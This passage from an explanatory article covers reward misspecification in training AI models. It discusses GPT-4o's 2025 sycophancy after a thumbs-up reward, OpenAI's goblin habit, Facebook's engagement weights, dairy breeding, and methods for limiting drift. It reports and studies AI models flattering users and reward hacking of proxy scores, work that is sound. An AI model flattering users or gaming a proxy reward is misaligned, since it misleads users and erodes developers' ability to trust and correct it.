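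Raters can introduce this fault into a learned reward. Someone may choose vegetables over ice cream for her health even though she dislikes the taste. If raters judge each step by what they expect to follow, standard reward learning can wrongly assign the expected benefits to the step itself. The researchers proved severe failure only for the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real rewards are unlikely to match their exact definition of the fault.

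*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, considers any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. It compares two robots that act without knowing what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising a random reward might rearrange the whole world to increase that reward. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces catastrophic outcomes unless the designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

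The conclusion depends on assuming that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, and that the system knows its environment and optimises perfectly. It is a warning about extreme capability and gives no threshold for present models. Consistent with this warning, some proxies in Pan and colleagues' simulations became harmful only with larger networks.

### Errors that do no harm

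Some errors in a reward are harmless, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how gradient training moves probability between outputs. In their simplest setting, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, changes at the rate

probability of the output × (its reward − current average reward)

If an output's reward is wrong but still below the initial average, the output generally loses probability anyway, so the error does little damage unless the output is truly among the best. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect at first, because such outputs gain probability slowly.

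The formula implies that mediocre outputs can slow training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The mediocre output's logit then grows 89 times as fast as the best one's, and the model can become stuck on the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. Rewarding that output less than it deserves avoids the delay, so an incorrect reward works better here than the correct one.

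Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier to begin with, the model sometimes learned only that one from the half-point reward, even though that reward is an equally weighted sum of both. It learned both from the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases, though, the half-point reward worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

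The researchers also adjusted the usual accuracy score for reward models to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. In tests with 13 reward models, the adjusted score usually predicted training results better than the original score did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Knowing which errors are harmless in theory is therefore not yet enough for developers to choose a reward model reliably.

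The result about improbable outputs does not make long training safe either, because the theorem covers only outputs whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the first table, flattering answers grew from 2% of the model's answers to most of them by the end. The theory also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network.

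### Do good properties stay together?

The answer with the highest composite reward is rarely the one with the highest V, just as the tallest people are rarely the heaviest. This mismatch at the extremes is a common reason for pessimism, but it doesn't by itself make V fall. In the running example, the equally weighted reward has a correlation of 0.85 with V. If the normal distribution held that far from the average, the answer with the highest reward out of a million would be 4.9 standard deviations above average on the reward and 4.1 above average on V, so the developer would get an excellent answer, though not the best one.

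Further optimisation may keep improving several good properties together if they share a cause. If careful reasoning makes answers accurate, useful and candid, selecting strongly for accuracy could favour more carefully reasoned answers and so raise all three. Some experiments suggest that models learn broad dispositions of this kind. Kundu and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity was roughly as harmless as one trained on a long list of specific rules.

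But bad traits can also cluster. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If traits cluster, the effect of rewarding approval depends on whether approval clusters with care or with flattery. These experiments also don't show that traits which change together under mild optimisation will still do so under strong optimisation.

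Whether further optimisation reduces candour depends on what still raises approval once an answer is clear and correct. If raters continue to prefer better reasoning, more optimisation can help. If the only remaining way to please them is to leave out bad news, candour will fall, and V will fall once the lost candour outweighs the extra approval. A developer using best-of-16 sampling can find out which is happening by reading the winning answers, but she can't find out before a long training run, because training may produce answers that the reference policy almost never writes.

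## What has happened in real systems with badly weighted scores?

In several well-documented cases, a total score improved while a property it did not measure got worse. GPT-4o flattered its users after an update in 2025. Facebook's ranking came to favour posts that made people angry, and American dairy cows gave far more milk but took longer to conceive. The evidence that the scoring caused the problem is much stronger for the cows than for GPT-4o, because researchers kept a comparison herd that was not selectively bred, while OpenAI published neither its reward weights nor a test of each part of the update.

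### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The new model flattered users more. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday the company began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

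Before launch, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet none of its deployment tests measured it. The company decided to launch because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

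The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both used similar information. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably score well on the reward and the test.

OpenAI's early assessment is that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It believes they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

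The drift law shows how a fairly small new component could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sycophancy has a correlation of −0.3 with the primary reward and 0.5 with the feedback reward, and that the two rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the feedback reward a weight of w, the covariance of sycophancy with the total is proportional to −0.3 + 0.5w. Sycophancy falls when w is below 0.6 and rises when w is above 0.6. At 0.6, the primary reward still supplies 74% of the total's variance, so a developer could easily think of the new signal as a minor addition.

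The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, since the earlier version gave more balanced answers. It doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's two statements include no measurements of sycophancy and no results for a model trained without the feedback reward. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

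### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced an odd habit to one component of a reward. Its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI discovered these increases only because it investigated verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the two words to be included.

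The increase didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4 used the words even more often. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the other settings. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

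To find the rest, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is close to the same-prompt comparison that the drift law requires.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. In the hint experiments of Soubki and colleagues, a habit learned on one set of prompts also carried over to another. According to OpenAI, habits can also spread between models because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later training, so a habit rewarded in one model can enter the next model's data. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples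 used to train GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. Removing a reward component doesn't undo its effects if the outputs it favoured have already become training data.

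The cause is clearer here than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified one reward and measured which outputs it scored higher. This is still weaker evidence than OpenAI would get by training the same model with and without that reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, so if later models mention goblins less, we couldn't tell from that how much each change contributed.

### Facebook's points

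In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The company responded in January 2018 by introducing "meaningful social interactions", a weighted total used to rank posts. Details became public in 2021 through documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the initial weights as one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment. Facebook multiplied the total by a number that depended on how close the people interacting were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

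The company set these weights in a little over a month. To choose them, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used results from experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how much this feedback would increase posting. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document doesn't mention asking users about the content of posts.

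The change succeeded by the company's main measures. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

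BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti was not a neutral source. But Facebook's researchers found a similar pattern. A memo from November 2018 reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same problem appeared among 13 other popular publishers and domains.

A related fault was that Facebook gave all emoji reactions the same weight, although people use them for very different purposes. An internal study in November 2019 found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more frequent on civic and health misinformation and on toxic civic posts than on other civic and health posts. According to a report from July 2020, the more "haha" reactions a civic post received, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy. The meaning of a reaction also varies between countries, which a single worldwide weight can't reflect. According to an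 internal note quoted by Metz, people in Myanmar see "haha" as an insult on a post that isn't meant to be funny.

The company first lowered the weight of "angry" from 5 to 1.5. In September 2020 it announced that "angry" would have a weight of 0, "love" and "care" a weight of 2, and the other reactions a weight of 1. According to the proposal, staff had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

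Cutting the weight of "angry" could have only a limited effect, because angry people also write comments. Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 200 likes and four substantial comments, and a political attack gets 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 15 substantial comments. With the 2018 weights, and ignoring the adjustment for closeness, the photo scores 320 and the attack 670. If the weight of "angry" is cut to zero and the other weights stay the same, the attack still scores 470.

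Facebook's ranking also favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on along a chain of reshares, and the company's researchers wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In early tests, reducing this component of the score for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. These tests are the best evidence that the weights themselves mattered, because the company changed one component and observed the result. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of the effect.

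When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other content, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test. According to her memo, he wouldn't launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. He was judging the correction by the total it was meant to fix. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding some tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

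The posts themselves also changed, which doesn't happen when a developer picks the best of n finished answers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, researchers at Facebook reported in April 2019. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. In Milli and colleagues' model, two identical producers' efforts to exploit the weights cancel out. If the parties' accounts are right, the parties' efforts didn't cancel out, because the competition made the posts more negative.

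These accounts come from the parties themselves, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. Wider trends are even harder to interpret. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but the rise followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, which could explain it without any change in ranking.

Facebook disputed how much the change mattered. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone said, adding that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. A spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She also said the company had tested several versions before launch. Stone's reply doesn't address the internal memos' narrower finding that the ranking rewarded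 outrage and spread some false content further.

### Milk and fertility

Dairy cattle provide the longest record of a property that declined because the score omitted it. The US national selection index focused on production until 1994, according to a geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding in Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. The usual measure of fertility is *days open*, the number of days between a cow's calving and her next pregnancy. *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*, by Norman, Guinan and colleagues, reports that days open rose by 37 days between 1960 and 2000 among Holsteins, the main American dairy breed. A study cited by Norman (2009) reports that the share of Holsteins in Florida and Georgia becoming pregnant in each three-week period fell from 22% in the late 1970s to 12% in the early 2000s.

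In 1986 the geneticist A. E. Freeman warned breeders that continued selection for production might reduce reproduction so much that they would have to select for fertility too. But nobody routinely evaluated fertility, because its heritability is only about 4%, as VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004) explain in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*.

A trait with low heritability is hard to improve through direct selection, but it can still change when breeders select for a correlated trait. VanRaden and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.38 between milk yield and days open, using records from over a million Holsteins. In their data, the time from calving to the last breeding had a standard deviation of about 75 days. With a heritability of 4%, the genetic standard deviation is √0.04 × 75 = 15 days. By the breeders' formula for correlated responses,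 each genetic standard deviation gained in milk yield should add about 0.38 × 15, or nearly 6 days, to days open, which adds up to weeks over several decades of selection.

An experiment at the University of Minnesota gives the best evidence that selecting for milk yield lowered fertility. From 1964, researchers there kept one group of Holsteins unselected and continuously selected another for high milk yield. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* compares the two groups with the national herd. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79% nationally, to 11,324 kg, and cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. The selected group followed both national trends, while neither yield nor fertility changed in the unselected group. Both groups were managed the same way, so better feed or different housing can't explain the difference.

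Estimates for the whole country differ on how much of the decline was genetic. VanRaden and colleagues calculated that genetic trends explained only about 40% of it, whereas Norman and colleagues attribute around 75% of the increase in days open to selection for yield. For an increase of 37 days, those shares are about 15 and 28 days. The Minnesota results seem to support the higher figure, but they come from one herd, and management may have lowered fertility on commercial farms in ways that it didn't in that herd.

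In 1994 breeders added to the index *productive life*, a measure of how long a cow stays in the herd. Infertile cows tend to leave early, and VanRaden and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.59 between productive life and days open. They observed that the genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped after 1994, and suggested that selection for longevity might be the reason. In 2003 breeders added fertility itself as *daughter pregnancy rate*, which predicts the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that will become pregnant in each 21-day period.

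Ag Proud (2018) reprints an official table of the weights in Net Merit, the national index, as percentages of total emphasis. We can roughly estimate the effect on fertility by multiplying each weight by the trait's genetic correlation with days open and adding the results. We treat the percentages as weights on traits measured in genetic standard deviations, and daughter pregnancy rate as the exact opposite of days open. A positive total means selection should lengthen days open.

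| Year of index | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life and udder health | Daughter pregnancy rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +20 | −11 | 0 | +9 |
| 2003 | +18 | −9 | −7 | +2 |
| 2006 | +15 | −13 | −9 | −7 |
| 2010 | +11 | −16 | −11 | −16 |
| 2018 | +14 | −8 | −7 | −1 |

In 2000, longevity and udder health offset about half of the pressure that production put on fertility, although the index didn't yet include fertility. The total pressure on fertility changed sign between 2003 and 2006. Of the 16-point change between 2000 and 2006, about nine points came from the new fertility score, and most of the rest came from reducing the weight on protein from 36% to 23%.

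The estimate leaves out several traits, including two more fertility measures added in 2014, and farmers don't have to choose bulls by Net Merit. It also predicts a slower decline in the late 1990s, but VanRaden and colleagues found a nearly flat trend. Still, it predicts a reversal at about the time fertility began to recover.

Fertility in the herds has recovered substantially. Between 2010 and 2020, the average time from calving to last breeding among Holsteins fell from 132 to 114 days, and the number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0. The time from calving to first breeding barely changed, going from 81 to 83 days, so the improvement came after breeding began. The share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy rose from 32% to 38%.

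Breeding explains only part of the rise in dairy cow fertility since 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that observed fertility has risen more than its genetic component, and attributes much of the difference to management, including programmes that schedule insemination. Genes still matter under the same management. In one study of herds that used a single reproductive programme for all their cows, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

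A revision to the fertility model for August 2026 raised a new doubt about the official genetic record. Ag Proud's *Reproductive performance evaluations enter a new era* reports that farmers have chosen to wait longer after calving before breeding their cows, as cows have become more productive. The old model assumed the same waiting period everywhere, so some of the effect of a farmer's decision to wait could look like poor fertility in the cow. The revised model accounts for each herd's waiting period. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026), the genetic trend in fertility appeared flat or declining under the old model but is rising under the new one.

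In a pre-release analysis, young Holstein bulls had an average fertility score 0.67 points above the breed's base, whereas the old model had put them 0.60 points below it. The Council stresses that only the measurement has changed, not the animals. So even after fertility had been in the index for more than twenty years, the official evaluation could still mislead breeders about whether it was genetically improving or declining.

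## How can unwanted drift be found and limited?

A developer who knows which property to watch can prevent much of its drift by rating a few hundred answers for it and using the ratings to choose the weights. In the running example, weights of 5 on approval and 4 on accuracy keep candour constant and retain 87% of the best possible gain in V. If she doesn't know which property to watch, she can only limit how far the model moves from the reference policy, which also limits the gains.

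### Rating a sample

Developers can look for drift with the least effort before training, by forecasting it from rated reference answers. If a developer computes the covariance of the ratings with each reward component separately, she can use the same ratings to forecast drift for any weights. With weights of 2 on approval and 1 on accuracy, the forecast takes about 260 ratings. Waiting to compare best-of-16 winners with ordinary answers would take about 165 ratings of each, or about 330 in total.

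The forecast can go out of date. In the earlier example of careless, candid and flattering answers, candour has a covariance with the reward of 0.45 under the reference policy, 0.16 at a strength of 1 and −0.16 at a strength of 2. The negative value means that further optimisation will lower average candour. A developer who tracked only the average could miss this, because 71% of answers are still candid at a strength of 2, a few points below the peak and far above the original 38%. A few dozen rated answers from that checkpoint (a saved version of the model) would be enough to show that the covariance has turned negative.

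Covariance with the reward is a less reliable guide to drift under gradient training. The developer can instead measure the drift that has already happened, as Soubki and colleagues did, by taking answers sampled from an earlier checkpoint and calculating how much more or less likely the new checkpoint is to write them. If people have already rated those answers, she needs no new ratings, but the method works only while the two checkpoints are similar enough that a few answers don't dominate the result.

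Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only at the end. They also suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward. This requires scoring every training answer for the trait, and the new penalty can shift other properties, as the length penalty did. When such corrections are used, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising from at least two reference policies and reporting the drift in length, confidence and sycophancy.

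### Weights that hold a property still

Breeders often want to improve some traits without changing others. Kempthorne and Nordskog (1959), in *Restricted Selection Indices*, adapted the Smith-Hazel index for this purpose. Write g_A and g_F for the covariances of approval and accuracy with candour. Candour has no expected drift if

w_A × g_A + w_F × g_F = 0

In the running example this is −0.4 × w_A + 0.5 × w_F = 0, which gives the ratio 5 to 4. With more components, many sets of weights satisfy the condition, and the best of them for V is

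b = P⁻¹(c − μg)

where μ is whatever number makes the drift zero. With μ at 0, this is the Smith-Hazel formula. Candour enters through its covariances, so ratings of a sample are enough and nobody has to score it during training.

The restriction selects the weights that would be best for someone who values candour differently from the developer. The term c − μg contains the components' covariances with V − μU, and μ is 1.20 in the running example, so weights of 5 and 4 are best for someone who values candour at 1 − 1.20 = −0.20. The developer values it at 1, and her best weights without the restriction would raise candour by 0.35 per unit of pressure. Holding candour still prevents this improvement, which she wants, and gives up 13% of the gain in V. The restriction is useful if she would otherwise have chosen weights of 2 and 1, which lower candour and achieve only 78% of the best gain.

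A restriction also suits a property that has a right level, such as candour, since too much candour can mean burying every answer in doubts. Goddard (1983) analysed cases where an animal's merit is not a linear function of its traits, and found that restricted indices match the best linear index only when the response to selection is very large. We can see why if the loss from a change in candour grows with the square of the change. The gains from approval and accuracy grow only in proportion to selection pressure, so under strong enough selection the loss outweighs them unless candour is held fixed. Under weak selection, the loss is too small to justify a strict restriction.

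How much a restriction reduces gain depends on how the traits are correlated. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement of two traits*, a comparison of breeding schemes, found that an unrestricted index achieved 13.5% more gain in total merit than a restricted one when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2% more when they were positively correlated. With a positive correlation, the restriction forces the breeder to pass over candidates that are good at both traits.

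An estimated drift of zero also has a margin of error. With 100 rated answers, the true drift could easily be 0.2 standard deviations per unit of pressure in either direction, which is more than the 0.12 fall the developer was trying to avoid. With 400 answers, the margin is about 0.1.

### Choosing the gains instead of the weights

A breeder may find it easier to say how much she wants each trait to improve than to put a price on it. The *desired-gains index* of Pesek and Baker (1969) starts from the wanted improvements and works back to the weights. If G contains the covariances of each target property with each component, and d lists the wanted gains, the weights solve

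Gb = d

when there are as many components as targets. The size of the gains still depends on selection pressure, so what the breeder controls is their ratio. The restricted index sets one of the gains to zero. According to *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, Mallard later generalised it to gains other than zero. Itoh and Yamada, in *Comparaison d'indices de sélection pour des gains respectant des proportions fixées*, proved that three methods for fixing the ratios of gains are equivalent, one of them a modification of Kempthorne and Nordskog's.

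With two components, our developer can fix one ratio. The table shows the drift per unit of pressure for three choices.

| Aim | Weights (A : F) | Approval | Accuracy | Candour | Share of best gain in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour stays still | 5 : 4 | +0.83 | +0.71 | 0 | 87% |
| Candour rises as much as approval | 3 : 14 | +0.39 | +0.98 | +0.39 | over 99% |
| Candour rises as much as accuracy | −5 : 6 | −0.54 | +0.71 | +0.71 | 50% |

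The last two aims sound similar, but one sacrifices almost nothing, while the other sacrifices half the gain in V and makes answers less popular than before training. The developer should therefore calculate the implied weights before committing to a set of gains. *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction* also notes that the sampling properties of the estimated gain in each trait are unknown. The uncertainty of the estimated total response is much better understood.

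### Limits instead of fixed weights

Increasing a component's score may improve true performance only up to a certain value, after which further increases lower it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this value the component's *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, and they train a model to reach these points without exceeding them.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward, METEOR, compared the wording with a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automated measures of wording quality and variety as a proxy for the true objective. When they trained on either component alone, this average rose and then fell.

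The two proxy points, the component values at which the true score peaked, also depended on each other. When the researchers modelled the true score as a function of both components together, it peaked at a different pair of values than when they considered each component separately. Limits based on the joint peak worked better in training than limits based on the separate peaks.

The training procedure keeps the KL divergence as small as possible while bringing each component to its limit. Each component has a weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, that changes during training:

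- While the component's average is below its limit, the weight rises.
- When the average is above the limit, the weight falls. In the version that requires an exact match, it can become negative and push the score back down.

Over five runs, this version did best by a small margin, followed by one that allowed components to exceed their limits. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The constrained method was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the limits 10% too high or too low reduced performance. A third version, which maximised the total while keeping each score below its limit, did less well, probably because training was unstable.

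For normal distributions, the exact-match version gives a desired-gains index for the components themselves. Suppose the developer wants approval to rise by 0.5 standard deviations and accuracy by 1. With β at 1, the weights settle at 0.31 and 0.94, and candour rises by 0.34. If she asks for 1.5 and 0.5 instead, the weights settle at 1.46 and 0.21, and candour falls by 0.48. Limits on measured scores therefore protect candour only if whoever sets them takes it into account. Moskovitz and colleagues could choose limits that worked because they had a measure of true performance, and they acknowledge that every version of the method needs some access to one.

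They also saved computation by searching for the limits during a single, longer run, though they still checked true performance repeatedly. The search sometimes settled on a local peak, and they caution that the range of workable limits was small enough for the starting guesses to include a reasonable one by chance. They tested only two reward components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, so it has no components to balance.

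Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the limits. That is true, but a developer who can occasionally test the model may find it easier to choose limits than to design a reward, because she can see when a score stops being useful.

### Limiting the total change

Everything so far requires the developer to name the property or to measure the true objective. If she can do neither, she can limit the KL divergence to some budget K. Suppose an unknown property U is normally distributed under the reference policy, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any trained model within the budget and any positive number t, a general inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives

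t × (new mean of U) ≤ K + log(average of e^(tU) under the reference policy)

For a normal distribution the last term is t²/2, so

new mean of U ≤ K/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). The same argument applies to −U, so a normally distributed property cannot shift by more than √(2K) of its standard deviations in either direction, even if nobody has thought of that property. A budget of K = 0.5 allows a shift of at most 1 standard deviation, and K = 2 allows at most 2.

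This is the worst case, when the reward is perfectly correlated with U. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of at most 1.8, so the bound is 1.9, but with weights of 2 and 1, candour falls by only 0.22.

With normal distributions, KL-penalised training with a budget of K shifts every property by √(2K) standard deviations times its correlation with the reward, so cutting the budget to a quarter halves both the harm to candour and the gain in V. To guarantee that no property moves by more than 0.1 standard deviations, the developer would need a budget of 0.005. V could then rise by only 0.18, even with the best weights, compared with 3.1 for the best of 16. If she knew that candour was the property at risk, she could use weights of 5 and 4 and raise V by 2.7 with no expected change in candour.

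The bound can also fail for properties that aren't normally distributed, including heavy-tailed ones. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains dangerous advice. Raising that to one in ten takes a divergence of only 0.37, but it is a shift of 3.1 standard deviations, when the formula would allow at most 0.86. K is also an average over prompts, so a model could stay within a limit of 0.5 but concentrate all its divergence on 1% of the prompts, where answers could change enormously. Gao and colleagues' comparison of training with best-of-n suggests that a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

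### A stricter measure of distance

The Price equation suggests a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. The drift of U is Cov(ω, U), where ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of ω is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², so no property can shift by more than √χ² times its own standard deviation. In the dangerous advice case, χ² is 9.8 and the bound is 3.1 standard deviations, which equals the actual shift.

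Laidlaw and colleagues recommend chi-squared as a penalty for a related reason. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true objective under a base policy (here, the reference policy), and say that *reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true objective worse than under that policy. If r is the correlation, they prove that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in I − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

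with both gains in standard deviations. While the right-hand side is positive, the developer knows that V has improved, even though she can't measure it. She does need to know r, or at least a value it certainly exceeds.

In the running example with equal weights, r is 0.85. With normal distributions and KL-penalised training, the guaranteed gain at a selection pressure of 1 is 0.37 standard deviations, less than half the actual gain of 0.85. The guarantee ends at a pressure of about 1.5, although V would keep rising. It also covers only V as a whole, so candour can fall while the guarantee holds. With weights of 2 and 1, candour falls all the way to a pressure of about 1.15, where the guarantee ends.

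The standard KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often each policy reaches each situation, which is called its *occupancy measure*. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are equivalent, but in longer tasks small changes in behaviour can accumulate. In the insulin simulator that Pan and colleagues used, one policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

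The table shows the median true reward over five runs in each of four settings, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher rewards are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
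| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising any of the four proxies without a penalty did serious damage. With a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, the traffic and insulin policies achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. The pandemic policy achieved only 11%. Its proxy leaves out political cost, and keeping the policy near the base policy can't supply that missing information.

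For the language model, the advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between KL runs. A larger reward model served as the true objective there, and the researchers didn't train on it directly because they found it could be hacked too. They also needed the true reward to find the best penalty strength, so a developer couldn't find it this way for an unknown property. Chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess should do less harm.

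### Using several reward models

Another precaution is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model may then score poorly with the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies this method in Gao and colleagues' set-up, which uses a large gold model in place of human raters. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews variants that need less compute, such as giving one shared network several output layers or averaging the parameters of separately trained models.

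*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models. The ensembles worked best when their members were pretrained with different random seeds, rather than only fine-tuned on preferences with different seeds. But they did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same errors.

The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share the same error about candour. If raters dislike hearing doubt, every model trained on their choices will learn to score it lower, and the models won't disagree about it. An ensemble could even make candour fall faster, because it measures approval more accurately and approval conflicts with candour. Suppose a single approval score contains random error with the same variance as approval itself. Selecting on that score raises approval by 0.71 standard deviations per unit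 of pressure and lowers candour by 0.28. Averaging five such scores with independent errors increases the gain in approval to 0.91 and the loss of candour to 0.37.

### Revising the score as training proceeds

If the developer can change the reward during training, she has to decide which answers deserve another look. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, send people the answers on which the reward model and the original language model disagree most. They compute

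conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

for each answer, comparing it with others to the same prompt. Human feedback on the high-conflict answers then improves the reward model, and the cycle can repeat. In one example, a reward model that had never seen examples of environmental damage gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, which the language model was unlikely to write. The researchers report better results on two alignment tasks, even with a biased reward model.

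The method assumes that the original model is strong and that its agreement with the reward model is mostly safe. Candour can drift even when they agree. If the original model often writes pleasant, evasive answers and the reward model scores them highly, nobody reviews those answers because the two models don't conflict. To catch this, the developer would have to add some randomly chosen answers to the review.

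Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse revision in the model they used to study omitted attributes. In their content platform example, suppose again that revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100.

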